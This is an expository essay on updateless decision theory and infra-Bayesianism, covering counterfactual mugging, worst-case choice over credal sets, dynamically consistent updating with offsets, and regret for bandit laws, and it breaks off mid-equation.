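# Early policy commitment and continued learning in bounded worst-case agents

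## What it means to commit early, to learn, and to plan for the worst

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the standard account, the agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be, revises it as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In updateless decision theory, the agent instead follows the plan that looked best before any observation arrived. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions and judges each plan by its expected reward under the worst one. An agent can combine the two approaches, but it is less clear whether such an agent can also keep learning.

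The case for committing early usually starts from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 on tails. The agent learns these rules at the same time as it learns that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, planning to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, and planning to refuse has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that knows the result prefers to keep its money.

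The agent has stopped counting the heads branch, though its preferences are the same as before and it makes no mistake about the coin. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where much of this work first appeared, calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, offered the chance to commit early, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy complained that agents following the classical theories would bind themselves to pay if they could, but have no internal means of doing so and need an "external crutch".

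How early an agent must get the chance to commit depends on its decision theory. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what a choice brings about, will agree to pay if the offer comes before the predictor scans the agent, because the agreement then affects the prediction. After the scan it will refuse, even if the coin hasn't landed. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and will agree any time before the coin is revealed. Both refuse once they know the coin fell tails. According to LessWrong, an exception is an agent that suspects it may be the predictor's simulation, which can have reason to pay under either theory.

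People still disagree about whether paying is right. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes once they picture the predictor as a regular part of their surroundings. Vladimir Nesov has pointed out that the slogan "rationalists should win" could count against paying, since the payer ends up poorer when the coin lands tails.

The figure of 45 also assumes that the agent will face this predictor. Suppose that, before meeting anyone, the agent gives probability q to this predictor and 1 − q to a contrary one that pays $100 to agents who would have refused. Paying is then worth 45q and refusing 100(1 − q), so paying is better only if q is above about 0.69. Once the first predictor turns up, an ordinary agent can ignore the contrary one, but an updateless agent still acts on its early beliefs, so its commitment may be poor if those beliefs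 were poor.

A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the same construction. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has a decision to make only when the coin falls tails and the predictor asks for money, so there are two deterministic policies, to pay or to refuse. An agent is updateless if it acts on the policy that was best by its initial beliefs, even where its later beliefs alone would favour another action. A commitment is a choice of future behaviour that the agent will not reconsider, and it needs no contract or outside enforcer.

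### One action at a time, or the whole policy

The first version of updateless decision theory, which later writers call UDT1.0, appeared in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The agent considers the programs that might describe the world, estimates how each would run if S returned Y on input X, and picks the Y with the highest expected utility. It never uses X to rule programs out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. It can ignore only the programs that its output on X does not affect.

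That is why a UDT1.0 agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Nobody asks it for money in the heads branch, but the predictor's behaviour there depends on how S would answer the request, so that branch stays in the sum. The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability a, paying has an expected value of 50a − 5 and refusing 50(1 − a), so paying is better when a exceeds 0.55.

Dai later noticed that an agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. In another coin-toss example, from LessWrong, an experimenter shows the agent how the coin landed and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1.0 agent may ask for $10. Suppose its prior treats the other choice as independent of its own, and as "$10" with probability r. Asking for $10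 is then worth 10r and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so the agent prefers $10 whenever r is above two-thirds. The simulated agent reasons the same way, so both choose $10, as the agent had thought likely.

Assuming a link between the two answers does not always help. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each receive $10 if they pick different letters from A and B, and nothing otherwise. If each copy assumes the other will match its choice, both letters look worthless. If each assumes the other will do the opposite, both letters look equally good, and the copies may both pick A because they break ties the same way.

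UDT1.1 fixes this by having the agent compare whole policies before it considers its input. The agent then looks up what the best policy prescribes for the input it received. In the example with two copies, there are four deterministic policies, and "1 says A, 2 says B" ties for best with "1 says B, 2 says A". Both copies break the tie in the same way, which now helps them because they follow the same policy and so give different answers. In the example with the coin and the two sums, asking for $20 whatever the coin shows beats the other three policies.

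McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible courses of events E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. It finds the mapping f\* with the highest total and, on receiving X, returns f\*(X). The calculation of f\* uses no input at all. An agent that remembers the result never has to work out another expected utility.

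An agent using UDT1.1 does all its deliberating before its first observation. LessWrong describes an updateless agent as one that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to consider each one beforehand. That description easily fits an agent that can work out the best policy whenever it wants. But an agent with limited computation has to stop searching at some point, and its commitments depend on when it stops.

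### What a fixed plan leaves room for

An agent that never updates can still learn, as an example in Dai's paper shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red.

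*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a sample run in which the agent starts by giving a probability of 0.5 that the next ball is red. This falls to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after a second, then rises to 3/7 after a white one. Once all five red balls are drawn, it is zero. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would make exactly the same predictions, yet the agent chose its rule before the first draw and never revised it. Committing to a policy does not by definition rule out learning, because a policy has an entry for every history, and those entries can differ as much as the evidence warrants.

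However, "learning" covers more than this. At the urn, the agent reacts to data as planned. It knew the contents from the start and had already decided what each possible run of colours would mean for its next prediction.

A harder task is to find out which hypothesis holds. Kosoy reviews the standard model of this task, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and receives a reward from a distribution it does not know. In a well-known method, the agent computes a deliberately optimistic estimate of each arm's reward and picks the arm with the highest estimate. Either the estimate is about right and the agent is rewarded well, or the rewards are lower than estimated and the estimate falls. Over many rounds, the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than someone who knew the best arm from the start, grows much more slowly than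 the number of rounds. The agent learns as it goes, but the procedure it follows is still a policy, which its designer could have written down in full before the first round.

An agent may also gain concepts or computed results that its plan did not provide for. If a green ball comes out of the urn, a policy that covers only sequences of red and white does not specify a response. Or suppose that a known formula fixes the order of the draws, but the formula takes a day to evaluate and the first draw is in an hour, so the agent commits to counting the remaining balls. By the next day it could predict every draw with certainty, but under the policy it must still say 4/9. The history of draws is the same whether or not the agent has finished the calculation, so a policy that depends only on that history cannot use the result unless the agent decided beforehand to treat the outputs of its own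 computation as observations.

Most of the trouble for early commitment comes from this last kind of learning. Real agents do it all the time, but an ideal UDT1.1 agent never does, because it has considered every history and finished every calculation before it begins. Dai suggests a low-computation approximation for the urn, in which the agent generates random policies, computes the average score of each, and keeps the best. An agent that commits after trying a thousand policies will probably be stuck with a worse rule than one that tries a million, even though neither has seen a ball. Dai also left open the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out, and used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for the answer.

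### Planning for the worst

Kosoy uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg with two urns. The first has known contents, like the earlier urn, and holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. People price two bets on each urn, one that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. They usually value the two bets on the same urn equally, but value both bets on the second urn less than those on the first.

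No single probability can explain this. If the agent thinks red has probability p in the second urn, its bet on red is worth 100p and its bet on black 100(1 − p). These add up to 100, as they do for the first urn, so the bets on the second urn cannot both be worth less. The subjects seem to distinguish between a chance they can quantify and one they cannot. Uncertainty that cannot be quantified is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. A credal set represents one state of such uncertainty as a closed convex set of probability distributions.

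Say the agent believes only that the chance of red in the second urn lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Under worst-case choice, or maximin, it values each option at the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set allows, and takes the option for which this is highest. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

min over ν in κ of E\_ν[r(a, b)],

where κ is the credal set, b is the unknown state of the world and r is the reward. The bet on red is worth 40, because the worst case is a chance of 0.4. The bet on black is also worth 40, because for black the worst case is a chance of red of 0.6. For the first urn the set contains one distribution and both bets are worth 50, which fits what Ellsberg's subjects do. Requiring the set to be closed and convex costs nothing, since filling in the mixtures and the boundary of a set leaves every worst-case value as it was.

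The worst distribution in this example depends on the bet. A Bayesian fixes the probabilities first and then compares options against them. A worst-case agent picks an option, and the distribution that counts is whichever one does most damage to that option. It is as if an opponent had read the agent's policy and then chosen from the credal set in reply. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), call this opponent Murphy. ("Diffractor" is Appel's pen name.)

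The value of randomising depends on what Murphy sees before choosing the mixture in the urn. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black, its chance of winning is one half whatever the mixture, so the randomised bet is worth 50, more than either bet alone. This holds if Murphy knows that the agent will toss a coin but must choose the mixture without seeing how it lands. If Murphy could see the result first, the value would drop back to 40.

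Kosoy observes that the mathematics is the same as for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but that the opponent is only a device for expressing caution about the uncertainty that is hard to quantify. The credal set also limits this caution, so an agent that is sure the chance of red is at least 0.4 does not plan for an urn full of black balls.

A program that plans for the worst can still learn. Kosoy imagines one that sets the traffic lights in a city whose residents drive to the beach or to the cinema. The total number of trips is steady on average, but the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, on what is showing, and on the light settings, which the drivers know in advance. The program can learn the average total from experience and plan for the worst split.

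The drivers in that example respond to the agent's plan, as the predictor does in counterfactual mugging. Unlike Murphy, who always chooses the worst, the predictor isn't trying to harm the agent. But in both cases the reward in one branch can depend on what the agent would do in another, so the agent has reason to judge its policy as a whole. Diffractor and Vanessa go further, claiming that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory.

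An agent with unlimited computation could start by choosing the policy with the best worst-case value and follow it permanently. Can an agent with limited computation do the same, and still keep learning, when it does not yet know the mathematics its choices depend on? If not, which future choices should it settle early, and which should it leave open?

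## Updating a set of probabilities without abandoning the plan

An updateless agent that has worked out its whole policy does not need to revise its beliefs. An agent with limited computation will usually leave some of that work until later, when it knows which history it is in. To follow the policy it would have chosen at the start, it needs revised beliefs that lead it to the same actions.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still wants to carry out the plan it made before. Bayes' rule ensures this when the agent has a single probability distribution and no predictor responds to its policy. The expected reward of a plan is a sum over possibilities. The agent can drop the possibilities that an observation rules out, because its next actions can't change what they contribute to the sum. It can also divide the rest by the probability of the observation, because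 that scales the value of every option equally. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that for an agent with one distribution, Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent update rule that does not depend on which options are available.

An agent with a credal set can end up abandoning its plan if it updates in the obvious way, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, and then chooses the option with the best worst case.

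### How separate conditioning reverses a plan

Suppose an urn holds red, black and yellow balls, and one third of them are red. The agent knows nothing about how the rest divide between black and yellow, so black has probability p and yellow 2/3 − p, with p anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent hears "not yellow", bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right. Hanany and Klibanoff use an almost identical urn, adapted from another of Ellsberg's problems.

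Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to bet on black, it wins when the ball is yellow or black, which has probability (2/3 − p) + p = 2/3 whatever p is. If it plans to bet on red, it wins with probability (2/3 − p) + 1/3 = 1 − p, which falls to 1/3 when there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. Randomising does not help, since any chance of betting on red lowers the worst-case probability of winning.

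When the agent hears "not yellow", it conditions each distribution separately. That answer had probability 1/3 + p, so the chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + p) and the chance of black p/(1/3 + p). If p is 0, the ball is certainly red. If p is 2/3, red has a chance of 1/3 and black 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is therefore 0 on black and 1/3 on red, so the agent switches to red. If it can toss a fair coin to choose the colour, it prefers to do so, because it then wins half the time whatever p is. But tossing the coin also departs from the plan, and judged from before the draw, it guarantees only a 1/2 chance of winning.

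The agent had planned for the possibility of hearing "not yellow". It still changes its mind because p affects the chances of both black and yellow. If Murphy sets p to 0, the agent can't win on black, but yellow, which also wins, is as likely as it can be. The loss and the gain cancel before the draw, but after conditioning the agent counts only the loss.

An agent like this has reason to avoid information. If it must bet without hearing the answer, it bets on black and is sure of 2/3. If it expects to hear the answer and switch to red, it is sure of only 1/3. By its own initial standard, it should be willing to give up as much as 1/3 to avoid hearing the answer. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent needs dynamic consistency to be sure that information will never have negative value.

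Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give a more extreme example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. An agent has to predict whether a variable Y is 0 or 1, and knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another variable, X, but doesn't know how X and Y are related. Its best plan before seeing X is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, which is wrong a third of the time. Once it sees X and conditions each distribution in its set on that value, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening that statisticians call "dilation". Its best worst-case choice is then to toss a fair coin, which is wrong half the time. This happens whichever value of X it sees, so the agent can tell beforehand that it will change its mind.

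Grünwald and Halpern call the resulting change of mind "time inconsistency". They reserve "dynamic consistency" for a related condition, under which an agent that would prefer one plan to another after every possible observation also prefers that plan beforehand.

In the example with X and Y, the agent could have kept to its plan by ignoring X. Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem to show that conditioning on less than the agent has seen does not always work. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant does not know how the host chooses a door when both of the others hide goats. If switching has a very small cost, the best worst-case plan is still to switch every time. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened will keep the first door to save the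 cost, while one who conditions each distribution on it will switch slightly less than half the time. Neither approach recovers the plan, and there is no intermediate amount of information to condition on.

### Keeping the excluded branches in the sum

The infra-Bayesian solution is to record what the excluded branches were worth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent replaces each distribution in its credal set with a pair (m, b), where m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a number called the offset. If a plan earns reward f, its value under the pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. Every offset starts at 0, and the agent judges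 each plan by its lowest value over all the pairs.

Suppose the agent observes an event L, and that g is the reward its plan would earn on each complete history. Every pair then changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + m((1 − L)g)).

In the second part, L is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, so the added term is the plan's expected reward on the branches that did not happen.

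For a given p, the agent at the urn starts with a measure of 1/3 on red, p on black and 2/3 − p on yellow. After learning "not yellow", it keeps the 1/3 on red and the p on black. It would have won 1 if the ball were yellow, so the offset becomes 2/3 − p. A bet on black is now worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3 for every p. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent still bets on black.

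| Bet after "not yellow" | Worst case before the draw | After conditioning each distribution | After the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair coin between them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The infra-Bayesian update preserves the values from before the draw because it only splits the original sum into two parts. If a plan matches the agent's own plan on the excluded branches, then under each distribution, the plan's reward on the remaining branches plus the offset equals its expected reward before the observation. The lowest of these totals is therefore unchanged, and so is the order of such plans.

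The agent needs both the restricted measures and the offset. Without the offset, it would value black at 0 and red at 1/3, and would switch as before.

The agent then renormalises, which corresponds to dividing by the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. It shifts and rescales all the pairs together so that a reward of 0 on every remaining history is worth 0 and a reward of 1 on every remaining history is worth 1. If these two rewards have worst-case values E₀ and E₁ after the first step, the agent subtracts E₀ from every offset, then divides every measure and offset by E₁ − E₀. In the urn example, E₀ is the smallest offset, which is 0 and occurs at p = 2/3. E₁ is the smallest value of (1/3 + p) + (2/3 − p), which is 1 for every p. Renormalising therefore changes nothing here, because the agent subtracts 0 and divides by 1.

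The decision stays the same under other limits on p, although the numbers change. If the agent knew that p was at most 1/2, the smallest offset would be 1/6 and E₁ would still be 1. Before renormalising, black would be worth 2/3 and red 1/2. Afterwards, black would be worth 3/5 and red 2/5. Renormalising subtracts the same amount from every option and divides by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. An agent that conditions each distribution separately drops a different offset for each one and divides by a different value of 1/3 + p.

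If the set contains only one distribution, renormalising removes the offset and divides the measure by the probability of the observation, which gives Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this by running two agents on four two-armed bandits, one Bayesian and one infra-Bayesian with a single pair of measure and offset. With the same random seeds, the two agents had exactly the same regret and chose each arm with the same probabilities.

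### What the agent has to remember

The offset depends on what the agent would have done on the branches that did not happen. The urn example doesn't show this, because the agent wins on yellow without having to choose anything. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example where it must choose. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

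The best deterministic plan is to say "tails" every time, which is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose the coin lands heads, which has probability one half in both environments. An agent that conditions each environment separately then sees two options that each yield 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. It is indifferent between them, although it was not before the flip.

An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update and had planned to say "tails" on tails has an offset of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" now is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

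Now suppose the agent had unwisely planned to say "heads" on tails. Its offset is then 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "heads" is worth 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so "heads" has the better worst case. The agent's best action has changed, even though the coin landed the same way, because it had planned a different answer for tails. If the agent had planned well but misremembered its plan this way, it would say "heads" and reduce its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.25.

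*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) introduced a rule of this form long before infra-Bayesianism, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains the approach. To compare two options after an event, the agent gives both the same outcome, h, everywhere outside the event, then ranks the completed options by its original preferences. If h is the reward the agent had planned for the excluded branches, this gives the same ranking as the infra-Bayesian update. The pairs also let the agent carry that reward forward through a long series of observations.

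Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different h, the best possible prize. They thought this suited a pessimist, who would be disappointed that the event had happened. With a set of distributions, the agent keeps only those that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. In the urn example, it would keep only p = 2/3, which gives black a chance of 2/3 and red 1/3, and would stay with black. But it keeps to its plan here only because yellow pays the best prize. If yellow paid nothing, the red plan would be worth 1/3 at the start and the black plan 0, yet after "not yellow" this agent would still bet on black. An agent that used its planned reward instead would have an offset of 0 and would keep to red.

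The two versions of the urn differ only in what yellow pays, and by the time the agent bets, it knows the ball is not yellow. If its updated beliefs depend only on what can still happen, it must make the same bet in both versions and so break one of its two plans. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this by letting the plan determine which distributions the agent conditions. When yellow pays 1, for example, the agent could keep only the distributions with p of at least 1/3, under which black is at least as likely as red. Black's worst-case probability would then be 1/2 and red's would be 1/3. When yellow pays nothing, the agent could keep only those with p of at most 1/3.

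Under this approach, the agent ends up with an ordinary set of distributions and no offsets, but Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the set must also depend on which other options were available. In their urn, adding a safe bet that pays 19/36 on either remaining colour doesn't change the agent's initial choices, but the agent has to discard more distributions to stick to them. An agent with offsets needs to know what its plan would have earned, but not which options it rejected.

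This may still take a bounded agent a lot of computation. It can store the offsets as running totals and does not need one for every distribution. Aryal and colleagues keep only the corners of the set, which at the urn are p = 0 and p = 2/3, because the update never creates new corners. But whenever an observation rules out a branch, the agent must know what its plan would have earned there under each of these distributions. If it had put off planning for that branch, it must now plan for a situation it knows will never arise. It can skip this planning only if the branch is worth the same under every distribution, because the offsets then all change by the same amount.

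With two possible observations at each step, there are about a million sequences of 20 observations, and by the end the agent has excluded all but one. Any of the excluded sequences may have contributed to the offset. An agent that plans as it goes to save work may therefore have to do much of that work anyway. Aryal and colleagues have not yet faced this problem at scale, since they tested their agent on small problems in which the state doesn't change and left planning over many steps for later.

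### Other ways to deal with the reversal

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of distributions an agent may hold. They require the set to be rectangular, meaning that if the agent takes the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities of what follows each observation from any others, the combination is also in the set. Murphy can then choose the worst continuation after each observation separately, without having to make another branch better. Grünwald and Halpern prove, for a single observation, that whatever is best after conditioning a rectangular set was also part of a best plan beforehand. The agent needs no offset and does not have to remember its plan.

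The set of distributions for the urn is not rectangular, because p determines both the chance of hearing "not yellow" and the chance of red afterwards. To make it rectangular, the agent would have to add distributions that combine different values of p. One of these would take the chance of "not yellow" from p = 0 and the chance of red afterwards from p = 2/3. Both chances are 1/3, so red would have a chance of only 1/9. Swapping the two values of p would make red certain. The agent would therefore have to allow for any chance of red between 1/9 and 1, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It would be consistent, because it would prefer red to black both before and after the answer. But it would value the plan to bet on black at 0, although that plan guarantees 2/3.

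Hanany and Klibanoff add that Epstein and Schneider require consistency only for a sequence of observations fixed in advance. Epstein and Schneider's approach suits an agent whose uncertainty has separate parts at each step. If one unknown quantity affects several branches, as in the urn example, an agent using this approach has to discard some of what it knows.

The agent can also accept that it will change its mind and plan around that. Robert Strotz described such agents in the 1950s. They correctly foresee what they will want later and treat it as a constraint on their plans. At the urn, such an agent predicts that it will abandon black, so it will pay to bind itself to black or to avoid hearing the answer. It never has to act against its preferences at the time, but it needs some outside means of binding itself, which was Kosoy's complaint about the classical theories.

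The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed the opposite, which he called resolute choice, where the agent follows its original plan even if it would now prefer something else. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as a way to do this without inner conflict, because the agent's updated preferences favour the plan. The infra-Bayesian update does the same.

One can also deny that there is anything to fix. On this view, once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, the prize for yellow should not affect its choice between red and black. Economists call the underlying principle consequentialism, which holds that preferences after an event should depend only on what can still happen. Pires accepts this principle and defends conditioning every distribution in the set. She argues that a cautious agent should not reject a distribution, even one that gave the observation a very low probability, unless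 it is sure the distribution is false.

Pires does require one link between the agent's preferences before and after it learns that an event has occurred. If an option is worth y after the event, then a plan that gives that option if the event occurs and a sure y otherwise should be worth y in advance. In the urn example, a bet on red is worth 1/3 after the agent learns "not yellow". A plan that pays 1/3 on yellow and otherwise bets on red is also worth 1/3 before the draw, as the condition requires. But the condition does not cover a plan under which yellow pays 1, so it does not prevent the switch from black to red.

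Grünwald and Halpern trace part of the disagreement to what the imagined opponent knows. They describe two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie picks before the observation, the agent's advance plan remains right throughout. If the bookie picks after seeing the observation, the agent is right to condition each distribution. The agent has no reason to change its mind in either game. It has a problem only if it plans for the first game and then acts as if it were playing the second. At the urn, nobody can alter the mixture after the draw, so the first game fits better. Conditioning would make sense against a real opponent who sees what the agent sees and can still respond.

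Even if the first game is the right one, an agent that has heard "not yellow" may wonder why its earlier point of view should count for more than its present one. Kosoy has replied that one could ask the same question about Bayes' rule. If probabilities are subjective, nothing forces an agent's beliefs today to follow from those it held yesterday. But an agent that could make its later selves act well by its present standards would make them dynamically consistent. Kosoy adds that this consistency matters especially for learning, because researchers define regret bounds from the agent's initial standpoint. An algorithm meant to satisfy such a bound should therefore stay consistent with that standpoint.

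This is a good reason for a designer who wants a learning algorithm to do well over its whole run, but it is less persuasive for an agent that cares only about its current bet. Kosoy also allows that an agent may have reason to trust its later reasoning more than its present reasoning, for example if it will have run computations in the meantime. Its beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways that the usual rule does not permit. The usual rule applies again if the agent treats the results of its computations as observations.

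## How a policy fixed in advance can still learn

An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update keeps to the plan it made before its first observation. If the plan was to do the same thing whatever happened, the agent will be consistent but learn nothing. Whether it learns depends on how it compared policies at the start, and especially on how much it thought the adversary could change from one round to the next.

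### Laws and regret

A classical learner starts with a list of possible environments. Each environment assigns a probability to every observation after every history and action, and the usual guarantees hold only if the true environment is on the list. An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a list of laws instead. A law limits the environment to a credal set at each step, and an adversary chooses within that set. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, compares learning a law to learning that a hot stove burns, which a person can do while knowing very little about the rest of the world.

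The simplest laws are bandit laws, where the credal set depends only on the action the agent has just taken. In Kosoy's traffic-light program, for example, each law specifies the average total number of trips and lets the adversary choose the split between beach and cinema.

An environment is consistent with a law if every distribution it produces lies in the credal set for that step. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets the distribution vary over time and depend on anything the agent has done.

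Suppose the agent acts for N rounds and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case reward of a policy π under a law L is

W(π, L) = min over θ consistent with L of E\_{θ,π}[(r₁ + … + r\_N)/N],

where θ is an environment and r₁ to r\_N are the rewards. Let V(L) be the highest worst-case reward that any policy achieves under L, which is what an agent that knew the law could guarantee. The average regret of π under L is then

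Reg(π, L) = V(L) − W(π, L).

A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each N, whose average regret tends to zero under every law in the class as N grows. The policies can't depend on which law is true, because the agent doesn't know.

Matolcsi states these definitions in terms of loss, which is 1 minus the reward, so the highest expected loss corresponds to the lowest expected reward. Matolcsi also uses an infinite series of rounds, gives later rounds less weight, and takes the limit as this discounting vanishes, which has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon.

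### Two arms and two laws

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. It considers two laws, which give these ranges for the probability that an arm pays:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Best guarantee for an agent that knows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6, from arm 1 |
| Law B | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4, from arm 2 |

If the adversary can switch laws every round after seeing which arm the agent has picked, arm 1 guarantees only 0.1 and arm 2 only 0.3. Past rewards put no limit on what the adversary does next, so the agent plays arm 2 forever. If the adversary had to choose the law before the agent picked an arm at random, the agent could guarantee 0.35 by playing arm 1 one time in six, but it would still have nothing to learn.

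Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a two-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change the probabilities within these ranges at every step. The agent always played the second arm, and would have continued even if the first had kept giving more rewards. They consider this correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward probability whenever the agent chose it.

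The agent can do better if the law stays the same throughout, even though the agent doesn't know which law it is. It can find out by playing arm 1, which gives a reward at least 60 per cent of the time on average under A and at most 30 per cent under B. Arm 2 is less useful because A allows every probability for it that B allows. One suitable policy is to play arm 1 for 200 rounds, then keep playing it if it has given more than 90 rewards and otherwise switch permanently to arm 2. The chance of settling on the wrong arm is at most about 1 in 8,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value.

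Over 10,000 rounds, this testing policy guarantees an average of almost exactly 0.6 under A. Under B, the test lowers the total reward by at most 200 × 0.3 = 60, or 0.006 per round, so the policy guarantees an average of about 0.394.

Maximin ranks each policy by the lower of its two guarantees. The testing policy is worth close to 0.4, while playing arm 2 for ever is worth 0.3 and playing arm 1 for ever is worth 0.1. No policy can guarantee more than 0.4, because that is the most an agent can secure under B. Worst-case choice therefore already gives the agent a reason to learn, but no reason to want more than 0.4 under A. If the agent correctly identifies A, then plays arm 1 in only a third of the remaining rounds and arm 2 in the others, it secures 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.4 under A, and maximin ranks this policy as highly as the testing policy.

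The result depends on the agent's set of distributions not being rectangular. A rectangular set would let the adversary follow one distribution in the first round and the other in the second, so the agent would again be guaranteed only 0.3.

Regret is measured against a separate target for each law. The agent's regret vanishes only if its guarantee approaches 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. The lazy policy fails because its average regret under A stays at 0.2, however long it runs. Each target is still modest, because it is what a cautious agent could guarantee if it knew the law. If arm 2 happened to give a reward 90 per cent of the time under A, an agent that only played arm 1 would have no regret, although it would have earned more from arm 2.

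Vanishing regret is a pass-or-fail test for a family of policies. To rank policies at a particular horizon, the agent can give each law a prior weight and add up the weighted guarantees. With a weight of one half on each law, the testing policy is worth ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5 over a long horizon, compared with 0.35 for playing either arm forever.

| Policy | Guarantee under A | Guarantee under B | Lower guarantee | Larger average regret | Value with equal weights |
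|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 for ever | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Arm 2 for ever | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Lazy policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Testing policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table gives the values that each policy approaches over a long horizon if the law never changes.

### Why weighting the laws is still worst-case choice

An agent that weights the laws may seem to have gone back to averaging, but it averages only over which law is true. Within each law it still assumes the worst. For a given policy, let μ stand for any behaviour of the adversary that A allows, and ν for any behaviour that B allows. Then

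½ min over μ of E\_μ[r] + ½ min over ν of E\_ν[r] = min over μ and ν of (½ E\_μ[r] + ½ E\_ν[r]),

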